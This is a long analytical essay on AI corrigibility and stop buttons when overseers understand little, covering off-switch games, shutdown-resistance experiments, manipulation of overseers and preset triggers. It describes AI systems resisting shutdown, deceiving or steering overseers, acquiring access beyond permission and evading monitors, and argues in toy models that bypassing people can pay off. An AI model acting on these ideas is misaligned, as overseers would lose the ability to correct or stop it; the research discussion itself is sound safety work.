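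*The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her use of the switch, and notes that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. For example, an assistant that has read ten years of someone's email may learn little more from that person pressing a button in confusion.

### How few mistakes it takes

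*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a system might not defer to people even when it is unsure what they want. The first is that it might not value learning. Good's theorem, which says that free information never hurts on average, applies only to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Developers may prefer a system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such a system can have reason to avoid information that might mislead it. Exact revision also takes too much computation in many large problems, so a real system would have to approximate it, and an advanced one would know that its revisions could go wrong.

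The second reason is that people's answers may be misleading. Neth adapts an example in which an AI assistant, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice always answers correctly, she accepts nine times in ten, and the bookings she accepts are worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a unit more than booking without asking.

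Now suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is fooling herself about what she likes. Asking is then worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice is answering a question about her own taste in hotels, which she knows better than anyone. Overseers judging a plan they can't follow would surely be wrong more than 1.2% of the time.

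A less confident Rob would tolerate far more human error. If it thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60, the same arithmetic gives a threshold of about 31%. Whether a system defers to fallible people therefore depends heavily on its prior, meaning what it believed before hearing from them. Neth considers this a serious problem for the whole approach. The off-switch game was attractive because a robot unsure of human values would ask, so developers would not have to specify those values correctly. But if the prior determines whether the robot asks, developers have to get the prior right, which Neth expects to be equally hard.

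Neth accepts that Rob is rational not to ask, and Alice may have no reason to complain if Rob's prior is reasonable. The example is more troubling when the system plans to stop climate change by a method that will permanently turn the sky orange, because a sufficiently confident system would go ahead with that without asking too.

Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's opinion if it could then ignore her. Learning her opinion can't make its decision worse if Good's assumptions hold, but having to follow it can. A system might therefore consult its overseers constantly and listen closely, and they might discover that they have lost their veto only when they try to use it.

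### When the overseer reasons perfectly but lacks a fact

A system can also have reason to bypass people who make no mistakes in their reasoning. Garber and colleagues show this with an example in which an AI assistant helps a woman delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

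| Her computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth zero. If the assistant always asks first, she can judge only by the version number. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

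They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. The improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which she would otherwise have refused in case it was modern. Even though she reasons perfectly and the assistant wants the same thing she does, she does best when it sometimes acts without her permission.

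Garber and colleagues also prove a general result that supports the objection. If the human's observations add nothing to what the AI already knows, the pair can do as well as possible even if the AI never defers. The result applies to an overseer who knows only what the system has told her.

Giving the woman more information doesn't always make the assistant defer to her more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks permission to run code when she knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, its best plan is to ask about one type of code and run the other without permission.

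Full disclosure by the AI would solve the problem in these games. If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, asking every time would have no downside, and she could make every decision herself. In the file example, telling her takes one word. But even full disclosure may not help with a plan that people can't understand.

These results assume that taking up the human's time has no downside, that there is only one decision, and that the AI maximises the same payoff as she does. Bypassing her is then good for her by definition. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff might leave out some of what people care about. For example, the woman may want to decide for herself what runs on her computer, even if that means fewer deleted files.

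### Obedience that doesn't depend on trust

The systems above obey only while they expect obedience to produce good results. An alternative is to build a system that stops when told, whatever it thinks of the person telling it.

Carey (2017) makes the case for this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) Carey considers a system with a 10% chance of a programming error in its account of what people value. Half the time the error is harmless, and otherwise it leads the system to do something that leaves people worse off by 50, whatever they tell it. This happens in 5% of cases, so the average loss is 2.5. The most anyone can gain in this game is 2, so people would be better off without the system.

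Adding a stop button doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey, because the same error makes it judge that carrying on is better. But if the programmers hard-code it to stop on command, the human can order a safe option worth 1 and press stop if the system does something else. That yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the system works and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. This works very well for an overseer who can recognize only flagrant failures, because she can notice that the system isn't doing what she asked without diagnosing the error.

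The arrangement fails if the system can find a way to avoid the button. Carey tries two fixes, both of which reward the system for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly, so the system is never useful. A reward exactly equal to what it expects from carrying on works only if avoiding the button leaves the system worse off. The system will avoid the button if doing so benefits it even slightly, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts.

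Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module with code that engineers could rigorously check, and that would work even if the rest of the system had serious faults. The system should also have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system but doesn't provide one. Checking the module's code is easier than checking that the rest of the system will leave the module alone.

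*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) instead proposes building obedience into the system's preferences. A finite bonus for obeying a stop command would not guarantee obedience, because enough remaining work could outweigh it. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 30, the system will obey when it has three tasks left and resist when it has four. If the bonus were infinite, every obedient plan would be worth infinity, so the system would have no basis for preferring one obedient plan to another.

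One proposal is for the system to rank plans the way a dictionary orders words, where second letters matter only when the first letters are the same. The system would first compare plans by whether they comply with the human's instruction to stop or to keep running, and would consider the value of its tasks only to break ties, so no amount of unfinished work could justify ignoring an instruction to stop.

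Benavoli and colleagues say their approach also requires surroundings that can handle the stop, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. They assume that human error affects only people's preferences about tasks, because a stop command is simple enough for anyone to understand. But an overseer may understand the command and still give it because of a false belief about what the system is doing. They also leave open how to build the preferences their approach requires into a real system. Current training doesn't reliably produce them, since several leading language models have sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

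With either design, people suffer from the overseer's bad decisions, since a system that always obeys will obey a toddler. In the first batch of a thousand tasks, the flagrant-only overseer's button gained 181 and the misled overseer's lost 19. People who don't know which kind of overseer they have are therefore better off on average with an obedient system than with one that ignores the button, as long as the chance that the overseer is flagrant-only exceeds 9.5%. They can doubt their overseer a good deal and still want the system to obey. If the overseer turns out to be hopeless, people can replace them without leaving that decision to the system, just as parents can take a car's switch away from a toddler.

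### The misled overseer

A system that obeys every press may still be able to prevent presses by controlling what its overseer believes. The preferences that Benavoli and colleagues propose make the system follow whatever instruction she gives, but don't stop it from influencing her choice of instruction. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out time, and that a system might accept a worse outcome now so it could manipulate the button later.

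In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) argues that manipulation is very hard even to define. He imagines an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. That is plainly manipulative, and a fair selection would be better. But suppose the billionaire asks the valet to teach him what makes a good charity. His vague ideas on the subject fit animal welfare, global health and low administrative costs, and the valet could lead him towards any of them. It isn't clear which would leave the billionaire in control.

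An AI could learn to avoid obvious abuses such as threats and lies. But Armstrong argues that no list of forbidden methods would be complete if the AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation. To judge whether it had manipulated someone, we would have to compare what they now believe and value with what they ideally should. The AI would then need to know people's true values, and if it knew those, it could act on them directly. Strong corrigibility would add little, though Armstrong thinks weaker forms could be useful while people are still developing safe AI.

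If he is right, an overseer's consent to such a system means nothing, because even though she can stop it at any time, the system can make sure she never wants to.

Christiano, whose broad notion of corrigibility Armstrong was criticising, replied in the comments that we can ask what the AI is trying to do. He objects if it is trying to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. He would ask the AI what it was trying to achieve, and an honest answer would let him correct it. If it lied, he could ask related questions and look for inconsistencies, and it would need ever more elaborate lies to keep him fooled. He hopes that such tests could separate a corrigible AI from one that is working hard to deceive people, with no blurry cases in between.

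Armstrong answered that misleading people with true statements is trivial. The valet could truthfully say that he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible. Christiano's test also requires overseers to spot the inconsistencies, which is hard for people who understand little.

Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a case that Christiano's test would miss. An AI openly offers to discuss whether Christiano should change one of his values, and it answers all his questions honestly. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of philosophical argument, and its effort to present them clearly makes them very persuasive. Christiano ends up with a mistaken value, though nobody tried to deceive him. He accepted that this could happen. He wants an AI that tries to help people in the way they want, and he doesn't expect it to eliminate moral error. The two agreed that protecting people's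 values from this kind of drift is a separate problem that corrigibility alone doesn't solve, though Christiano gives it a lower priority.

Armstrong's hour-long conversation is an extreme assumption, and a much less persuasive system could still make a stop button nearly worthless. If the system could explain away nine in ten of the warning signs that would otherwise have led to a correct press, the overseer who presses only in flagrant cases would prevent an average of 20 units of harm instead of 200, and the gain from the button would fall from 181 units to 1.

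The system would have less influence if the overseer got some of the evidence from elsewhere. The defrauded investor, for example, might expose the fraudster by calling the bank that is supposed to hold her money. Armstrong's argument is strongest for an AI that advises people all day and supplies most of what they know about its work, and weaker for one that runs a warehouse whose manager can count the boxes.

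Even a well-meaning system might have reason to withhold information from its overseers. Garber and colleagues consider a human who doesn't ask why the AI chose to consult her. In some of their games, giving her more information makes the result worse, because she uses it without accounting for the information the AI already has. An AI acting in her interest could then prefer that she know less. They also cite earlier work in which assistants had an incentive to tamper with what humans could observe.

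### Fewer warning signs

As systems become more capable, their overseers may see fewer signs of danger. A system with aims that people would reject reveals them if it acts too early. To avoid this, it has to be good at hiding what it does and at judging whether it would succeed, and these abilities may develop at different rates. A system that hides well but overestimates its chances is likely to be caught, whereas one with better judgment may leave no evidence until it acts.

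This gives some reason to expect early warnings. If abilities grow gradually from one system to the next, some system will probably overestimate itself and fail visibly. The escapes of 2026 were obvious once people had found them. But developers then repair the faults they see, and later systems may learn from published accounts what gave the earlier ones away. GPT-6.2 Astra's improved ability to evade monitors in some tests also suggests that later systems may be harder to catch. Overseers may therefore get most of their warnings from systems too weak to do much damage.

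People also need to know what a warning means. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online essay, uses the example of OceanGate, whose carbon-fibre submersible imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. The company had measured changes in hull strain but had no mature theory for telling which readings were dangerous. The essay argues that people are in the same position with superintelligent AI. This is a good argument about subtle signs, such as a small change in a test score, but it applies less to flagrant ones.

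### A system that has to look harmless

Defenders of the button can reply that it is still useful if it only makes a system avoid flagrant acts. If such a system could poison a reservoir only by doing something that would make everyone reach for the button, it won't poison the reservoir, and the button will have worked without anybody pressing it.

Suppose the two catastrophes in the first batch of a thousand tasks are deliberate, and the system could carry out one of them only in plain sight. Because the overseer would stop that one, the system gives it up and carries out the other without being noticed. The overseer has prevented 200 units of harm and lost the usual 19 to false alarms, so the net gain is again 181, even though every press was a mistake. Anyone who judged the overseer by that record would take the button away and lose the benefit.

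If the system could carry out both catastrophes quietly, an overseer who lost 19 would have the same record. So the button's value as a deterrent depends on how much harm is impossible to disguise. Some surely is, at least for now, since it is hard to imagine seizing a power station discreetly. But Garber and colleagues cite research which found that when people see only part of what an AI does, training it on their approval can lead it to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws. A system that has to look harmless may likewise just get better at looking harmless.

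The button also deters the system only if the system expects its overseers to press it. If they have already ignored several alarms, it has less reason to hold back. Their incompetence matters even if they never face a real emergency, because the system can learn from small incidents how they would react to a large one.

The system has to look harmless only while the button works. A dishonest bookkeeper who can take only small sums unnoticed may still work towards becoming the person who signs the accounts. An AI system might similarly ask for wider access to fix a fault, take over maintaining the logs, and move its work to servers that its overseers can't switch off. Each request could have a sensible explanation, and the overseers might approve them all. The deterrent is therefore strongest if disabling the button takes steps so obvious that even people who know little about the system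 can see they are about to lose the power to stop it.

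## Which parts of corrigibility survive when overseers understand little?

Soares and colleagues set four conditions for corrigibility. The first covers both halting a system and changing it, and a crude stop button relies only on the part about halting. A system that persuades its overseers to give up control breaks other conditions, even if it has never ignored the button.

The table separates halting the system from changing it, because the two require different things of the overseer. The entries are rough judgements of how much each part of corrigibility is worth, with reasons.

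| What the system does | Informed overseer | Flagrant-only | Uninformed | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the overseer halt it | High: they stop most harm | Some: they stop harm that anyone would recognise | None, unless others investigate during the halt | None or less: they press at the wrong times |
| Lets the overseer change it | High: they can repair the fault and keep the system | Little: they can restore an old version but not design a better one | None or less: they are guessing | Less than none: the system can steer the changes |
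| Doesn't manipulate or deceive | Moderate: they can check a lot for themselves | High: they depend on a few plain signs | Little, unless the system also reports its own doubtful plans | Highest: they get back whatever judgement they have |
| Repairs or reports broken safety measures | Moderate: they would find many faults anyway | High: they may not notice a dead button until they need it | Only for a better overseer who takes over later | Little: they can't rely on the reports |
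| Stays correctable as it changes | High: they keep a button they use well | High: they couldn't tell that a new subsystem ignores the button | Only for a better overseer who takes over later | Only for a better overseer who takes over later |

### Halting and changing

An overseer can halt a system after judging only that something is wrong, but they also have to know what would be better in order to change it.

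Suppose that a task will do harm L if it goes ahead as it is, but will yield a gain G if somebody repairs the fault first. Halting yields zero. An overseer who changes the system and lets it carry on gets G with probability c, the chance that the change works, and otherwise suffers the harm. Changing is better than halting only if

c > L / (L + G)

For a mild harm in the thousand-task example, L is 5 and G is 1, so the overseer must be more than 83% sure of the repair. For a catastrophe, L is 200, so the overseer must be more than 99.5% sure. An overseer can be confident that the AI should stop but much less confident about how to repair it, like a train passenger who smells smoke but doesn't know which wire to cut.

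The overseer can also halt the system now and let somebody else change it later. Carey and Everitt observe that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections, so the right to halt it also protects people's right to correct it. But the same threshold applies when people decide whether to restart the system, unless they can test the repair somewhere safe.

An overseer who notices only flagrant faults can make one kind of change fairly well. They can go back to an earlier version, though this works only if the fault is new. A hospital manager may not know why the new scheduling software books two operations into one theatre, but she can return to last month's version because she remembers that it didn't.

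Giving a misled overseer the right to change the system does more harm than good. If she can only halt it, the worst she can do is interrupt good work or let bad work continue. If she can also change it, the system may persuade her to remove a safeguard or give it more access while she believes she is correcting it.

### Why honesty matters more to a poor judge

If the system explains away the one catastrophe that the flagrant-only overseer would have stopped in the first batch of a thousand tasks, the button goes from a gain of 181 to a loss of 19. An informed overseer who is fooled about the same catastrophe still stops the other one, along with 40 mild harms, so their gain falls by only about a third, from 581 to 381. The informed overseer is also more likely to see through the explanation.

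A ban on lying wouldn't be enough to protect an overseer who relies on so few signs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving an AI five goals in order of priority: to wait for approval, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid closing off options, and do its task. The goals are weighted so that success at the task can't make up for failing at the others. Nayebi notes that a true message can still leave out crucial information, and relies on the fourth goal to deal with this.

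That may leave a gap, because when several true messages satisfy the fourth goal equally well, the AI picks the one most useful for its task, taking into account how the human will respond. This is fine if the AI understands its task correctly, but if it doesn't, it can mislead people by choosing among true statements, like the billionaire's valet.

Other designs make a system indifferent to whether anyone stops it. Carey and Everitt find that such a system has no incentive to influence the decision, but also none to keep the human properly informed. An informed overseer might find out what they need to know, but one who can recognise only flagrant problems may not realise there is anything to ask about.

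Even Carey and Everitt's conditions allow some manipulation. Their example is an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The result is good overall, so an attentive human has no reason to ask for a shutdown. But the extra computing power may make the AI's next plan harder to judge.

### What is left of the guarantee

Carey and Everitt's guarantee is that the human's expected utility is at least zero with any system they call shutdown instructable. Such a system is obedient and cautious, and it ensures that its human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for a stop whenever stopping is better on average, given what they can observe. Whether a system qualifies can therefore depend on who oversees it.

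An overseer who presses the button only at flagrant signs can pass the vigilance test despite letting so much harm through, because the test depends on what the overseer can observe. In the first batch, the overseer sees a warning sign in 20 tasks, which would lose 181 in total if they went ahead. The other 980 look harmless and are worth 491 in total, even though they include a catastrophe and 48 mild harms. If the warning sign is all the overseer has to go on, stopping the 20 and allowing the 980 is what vigilance requires, and the guarantee holds in full.

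In the more dangerous batch, the same overseer stops about 24 tasks, and the remaining 976 lose 317. A vigilant person would have stopped those as well, which means never running the system. The guarantee fails, but we can say how badly it might fail. Let m be the chance that the overseer allows something they should have stopped, and let ℓ be how much worse carrying on is than stopping in those cases, on average. If the system is obedient and cautious, then

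expected utility ≥ −mℓ

In the more dangerous batch, m is about 0.976 and ℓ about 0.325, so the bound is −0.317 per task, or −317 per thousand.

To overseers, 20 alarms in a thousand tasks look much the same as 24. They behave the same way in both batches but are vigilant in only one, and they can't tell which from the alarms. They would have to learn it from the damage or from somebody who understands the system better.

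Carey and Everitt also prove a stricter result. Suppose that the human's preferences change, and their orders change too, in some way that doesn't make them less vigilant. If the system is obedient and ensures vigilance, the human will do at least as well as they would by shutting it down, whatever the change. If the system fails to do either, some change of preferences will leave the human worse off than shutdown would, because the proof allows the loss from a single lapse to be arbitrarily large. The theorem shows only that an imperfect overseer has no guarantee against every possible loss, so their button could still be worth having on average.

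Nayebi shows that a corrigible AI can still be harmful if the human overseeing it is not vigilant. In one of his examples, the AI always waits for approval and tells the truth, but the human approves everything, and every action is worth −2 to the human. Switching off is worth −1, which breaks the caution condition too, so even a careful human could only have halved the loss. He also gives an example of a beneficial AI that is not corrigible. It disables its switch at once and does something mildly useful.

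Carey and Everitt offer a method for building shutdown-instructable systems, but acknowledge that applying it directly would require the human's true utility function. Anyone who had that function could build an AI to maximise it, and would have much less need for a stop button. More practical aids include AI advisers that debate a plan's merits in front of the human, and training an AI to spell out the consequences of its plans. These might help a flagrant-only overseer recognise more harm, but nobody knows whether they would bring the overseer close enough to perfect vigilance.

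### Shutdown only in a catastrophe

Overseers who can recognise only the plainest dangers might not need a system that obeys every request. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defines a "catastrophic shutdown problem", which is to design an agent that:

1. shuts down on request in circumstances where its actions would lead to existential catastrophe,
2. doesn't try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and
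3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Thorstad chose this scope to examine an argument about human extinction. When asked why nobody would just switch off a dangerous AI, people who fear extinction often reply that it is hard to build a capable AI that would allow it. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for this reply need much more support.

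One such argument is that an AI can pursue almost any goal better if it stays on. Thorstad responds that an AI may have several goals, and that an existential catastrophe would hinder many of them. Even if it generally prefers to stay on, it might not resist a request to stop when carrying on would cause such a catastrophe.

The experimental evidence is also thin. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided being shut down in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to comply,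 and the resistance disappeared.

These models would have done no harm by continuing to solve problems, so the study is only weak evidence that an AI would resist a stop during a catastrophe. For the same reason, the success of clearer instructions is only weak evidence that an AI would comply.

Thorstad also considers the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its button from being pressed if it expects better results without the press. Thorstad replies that a request to stop changes the situation. The request is evidence that something terrible may be about to happen, which may make the agent want to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also prefer to comply once they have asked, as Thorstad's dog drops something disgusting when told to, even though the dog would rather eat it.

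The first of these reasons depends on which overseer makes the request. In the first batch of a thousand tasks, the chance of catastrophe is one in 500 before any request and one in 20 after a request from the flagrant-only overseer. A well-meaning system that knew this would expect to lose about 9 units by carrying on after such a request, so it would stop. If the overseer were uninformed, the chance of catastrophe would still be one in 500 after a request and the task would still be worth 0.31 units on average, so the system would carry on. An overconfident system that put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 would carry on even if the flagrant-only overseer asked it to stop, because the request would raise its estimate only to about one in 3,800.

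The dog's reason for complying is more useful to an owner with poor judgment, because the dog doesn't need to think that its owner knows anything about food. It is unclear whether developers can give an AI an equally dependable concern for people's wishes, even when the AI is sure they are mistaken.

Thorstad's problem suits an overseer who notices only flagrant harms in some ways. It sets no requirements for mild harms, which such an overseer would miss anyway. It also leaves out Thornley's requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, because encouraging people to stop it might be good if it is heading for catastrophe. An AI that asked people to switch it off would give them a warning that anyone could recognise.

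But a flagrant danger need not be existential. The explosion at Lac-Mégantic killed 47 people, and an AI that met only Thorstad's conditions could ignore a request to prevent a similar disaster. All the recorded cases of ordinary people noticing danger in time are of this smaller kind. A danger that could kill everyone might give no visible sign until it was too late, and the first condition helps only if somebody makes the request.

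### How much performance is the button worth?

Thorstad also complains that some methods of making AI accept shutdown carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the AI worse at its work. His example is a training method by Cullen and colleagues. It teaches an agent to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, so that it has no reason to resist being stopped. They tested the method in a simple grid where the agent collects coins and can step on a button that gives it more time.

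Suppose that a short run in such a grid yields one coin and a long run yields two. An ordinary agent learns to extend its run and collects two. Cullen and colleagues' agent picks each length half the time and averages 1.5, a loss of 25%. If the long run yielded 101 coins, their agent would average 51, a loss of nearly 50%. Thorstad points out that the number of coins lost has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues know this, and their measure of usefulness covers only how well the agent does given the length of its run.

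Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on who holds the button. Suppose the choice is between a system that ignores its button and one that obeys but gets a fraction t less value out of every good task, while its harmful tasks stay just as harmful. In the first batch, the system that ignores its button yields 310. With a flagrant-only overseer, the obedient one yields

931(1 − t) − 440

since 931 good tasks survive the false alarms and 440 units of harm get through. This is better than 310 only if t is below about 19%. With an informed overseer, only 40 units of harm get through, and the obedient system is better as long as t is below about 62%. A 25% loss would therefore be well worth accepting for an informed overseer, but not for a flagrant-only one, whose button had a residual value of 28% before any such loss. Even for a system whose potential harm equals its potential good, where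 a poor overseer's button is worth most, the limit for this overseer would be about 30%.

This supports Thorstad's concern, but he has only one main example, from a toy problem that gives the agent an unusually strong reason to prolong its run. Other ways of getting an AI to accept shutdown may involve a much smaller loss. In the maths experiment, three models stopped resisting when given a few words of instruction. If that worked reliably on more capable systems, even a button whose overseer notices only flagrant problems would easily be worth the loss.

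### Corrigibility as the only goal

Some researchers want far more from an AI than obedience in a catastrophe. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only basic goal. The AI would aim only to give its "principals", the people it answers to, the power to understand, guide and correct it. It would do useful work because they asked for it, and would keep itself running only as long as they wanted.

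Potham and Harms argue for a single goal because any second goal could give the AI a reason to resist correction. They also hope that a nearly corrigible AI would want to become more corrigible and would help its principals find its remaining faults, whereas an AI that was nearly right about human values might defend its mistakes.

If this worked, overseers wouldn't have to stay as ignorant as the objection assumes. The AI would explain its reasoning, admit its uncertainties and point out its own possible flaws. If it were told to maximise a company's profits, it would ask over what period, within what limits, and whether it should warn of harm to others. An overseer who would otherwise notice only obvious problems could then recognise subtler ones.

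However, some plans may be impossible to explain in a way people can follow. Defenders can reply that a corrigible AI would slow down to a pace its principals could manage and prefer steps they could reverse. In one of the paper's training stories, an AI finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door, because its principal can let the food get warm later but can't reverse spoilage, and then tells the principal what it did. An AI that treated everything this way would be safer with ignorant principals, but it might have to leave much of its most valuable work undone. That would also be a safety tax, and it would be larger when the principals understood less.

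A corrigible AI would also carry out its principals' mistakes. In another story, the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. Potham and Harms count this as a failure of corrigibility, as they do when an AI refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. With principals like that, an AI they can only halt might be safer than one that does whatever they say.

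Potham and Harms therefore want certification programmes to check that principals have the technical competence, ethical grounding and decision-making ability for the role. They also call for audits, legal liability, and technical limits that would block certain harmful actions even if the principal ordered them. These limits are hard to reconcile with their demand for unconditional deference. By calling for certification, they also concede much of the objection, since the full version of corrigibility seems to need better overseers than the stop button does.

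Their paper sets out a research plan, including tests on models of different sizes, but reports no results. When Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice. Harms has since withdrawn a formula he proposed for measuring corrigibility, because an AI that maximised it could have reason to ruin the world. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion with Harms, Jeremy Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent AI behave any better on an early enough attempt. His doubt matters most for overseers who understand little, because they would need the AI's help to find its faults and would have the least reason to trust that help on an early attempt.

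## Can a stop be arranged so that it needs less judgement?

Overseers who would judge badly at the button may judge better if they decide a month beforehand when to press it, with time to think and engineers to ask. They can also share the decision with other people or leave part of it to the AI system. These arrangements still require judgement, but it may be a kind that people are better at.

### Preset triggers

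A preset trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that halts a system without anyone having to make a judgement at the time. For example, lifeguards who must clear a swimming pool at the first thunder don't have to estimate the chance of a lightning strike. For AI, the trigger can be something a system does or something it is able to do. A trigger based on ability suits overseers who understand little, because they don't have to catch the system doing harm.

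OpenAI first published such conditions in December 2023, in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It therefore paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

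The framework had already decided much of the response. According to Axios, it required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI also acted without proof that Astra was Critical. It is much easier to conclude that danger can't be ruled out than to conclude that a model is dangerous, and a small chance of danger can justify a pause that does little harm.

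OpenAI still had to use judgement to decide whether the condition applied. The definition doesn't say how many systems count as "many", and the company relied on its own tests and expert assessments. OpenAI can also change the conditions. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. A rewrite can tighten or loosen a trigger, and by then a company may know which of its models the change would affect.

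Even a poor test of capability can be useful. Suppose that a new system is equally likely to resemble the first batch of a thousand tasks or the more dangerous batch with ten catastrophes. With a flagrant-only overseer at the button, the first yields 491 and the second −317, so running the system is worth 87 on average. A perfect test that kept the dangerous system off would raise the average to about 245. If the test gives the wrong answer with probability e for either system, the average is

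245.5 − 404e

This is better than 87 as long as e is below about 39%. But if the dangerous system can always pass by hiding its abilities, the trigger stops only the safer one, and people would be better off without it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September training guidelines therefore recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds that block further progress if they do.

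Triggers based on conduct can be simpler. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that under the same guidelines a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A suspect run therefore pauses even if the overseer is absent or asleep, though an overseer who answers the alert still has to decide what it means. OpenAI also halts work automatically if its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Whether a model has got online is a question of fact that overseers can settle without knowing why it did so.

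An automatic stop can still fail, as OpenAI's did in September. The company has since built a control room that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research job doesn't need its own shutdown procedure.

The choice of condition also affects how early a trigger fires. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants OpenAI to count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. That would give overseers more warnings before any damage, but someone would have to judge what the model intended.

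On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed capability limits for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building past each limit, and the first limit would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman also accept part of the objection to the stop button, warning that people could lose control of even a well-intentioned system if it far exceeded their understanding.

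To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. A single number would be easy for a regulator to read. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI publishes, because they come from the company's internal code. A regulator who used such values would need little judgement about AI, but would still have to decide which laboratories to trust.

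### Stopping unless somebody renews permission

Many trains have a dead man's handle, a handle or pedal that the driver has to keep pressed. If he collapses and lets go, the train brakes without anyone having to notice that he is ill. An AI system can work similarly, with a permission to run that expires unless somebody renews it.

If permission lapses by default, the system stops when overseers do nothing. In an earlier example, the hit rate was only 24%, partly because people who saw a danger in time pressed the button in just half of the cases. With lapsing permission, they would only need to withhold the renewal, and if they always did, the hit rate would double to 48%. In the first batch of a thousand tasks, with 2% false alarms, the total would rise from about 445 to about 598. Some overseers would forget to renew permission for harmless work, but they would have to miss more than roughly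 a quarter of all renewals before the arrangement did worse than the button.

An AI that stops unless its permissions are renewed is safer only if uneasy people withhold their approval. A manager with forty permissions to renew every Monday may soon sign them all without reading, which would defeat the safeguard.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building a dead man's switch into AI chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. A block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. To get more, it generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who returns a licence signed for that number alone, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation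 uses one unit, and the block stops working when the allowance runs out.

Petrie chose this design because people can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The large number of blocks makes tampering difficult, since a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts of the chip that the blocks control. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

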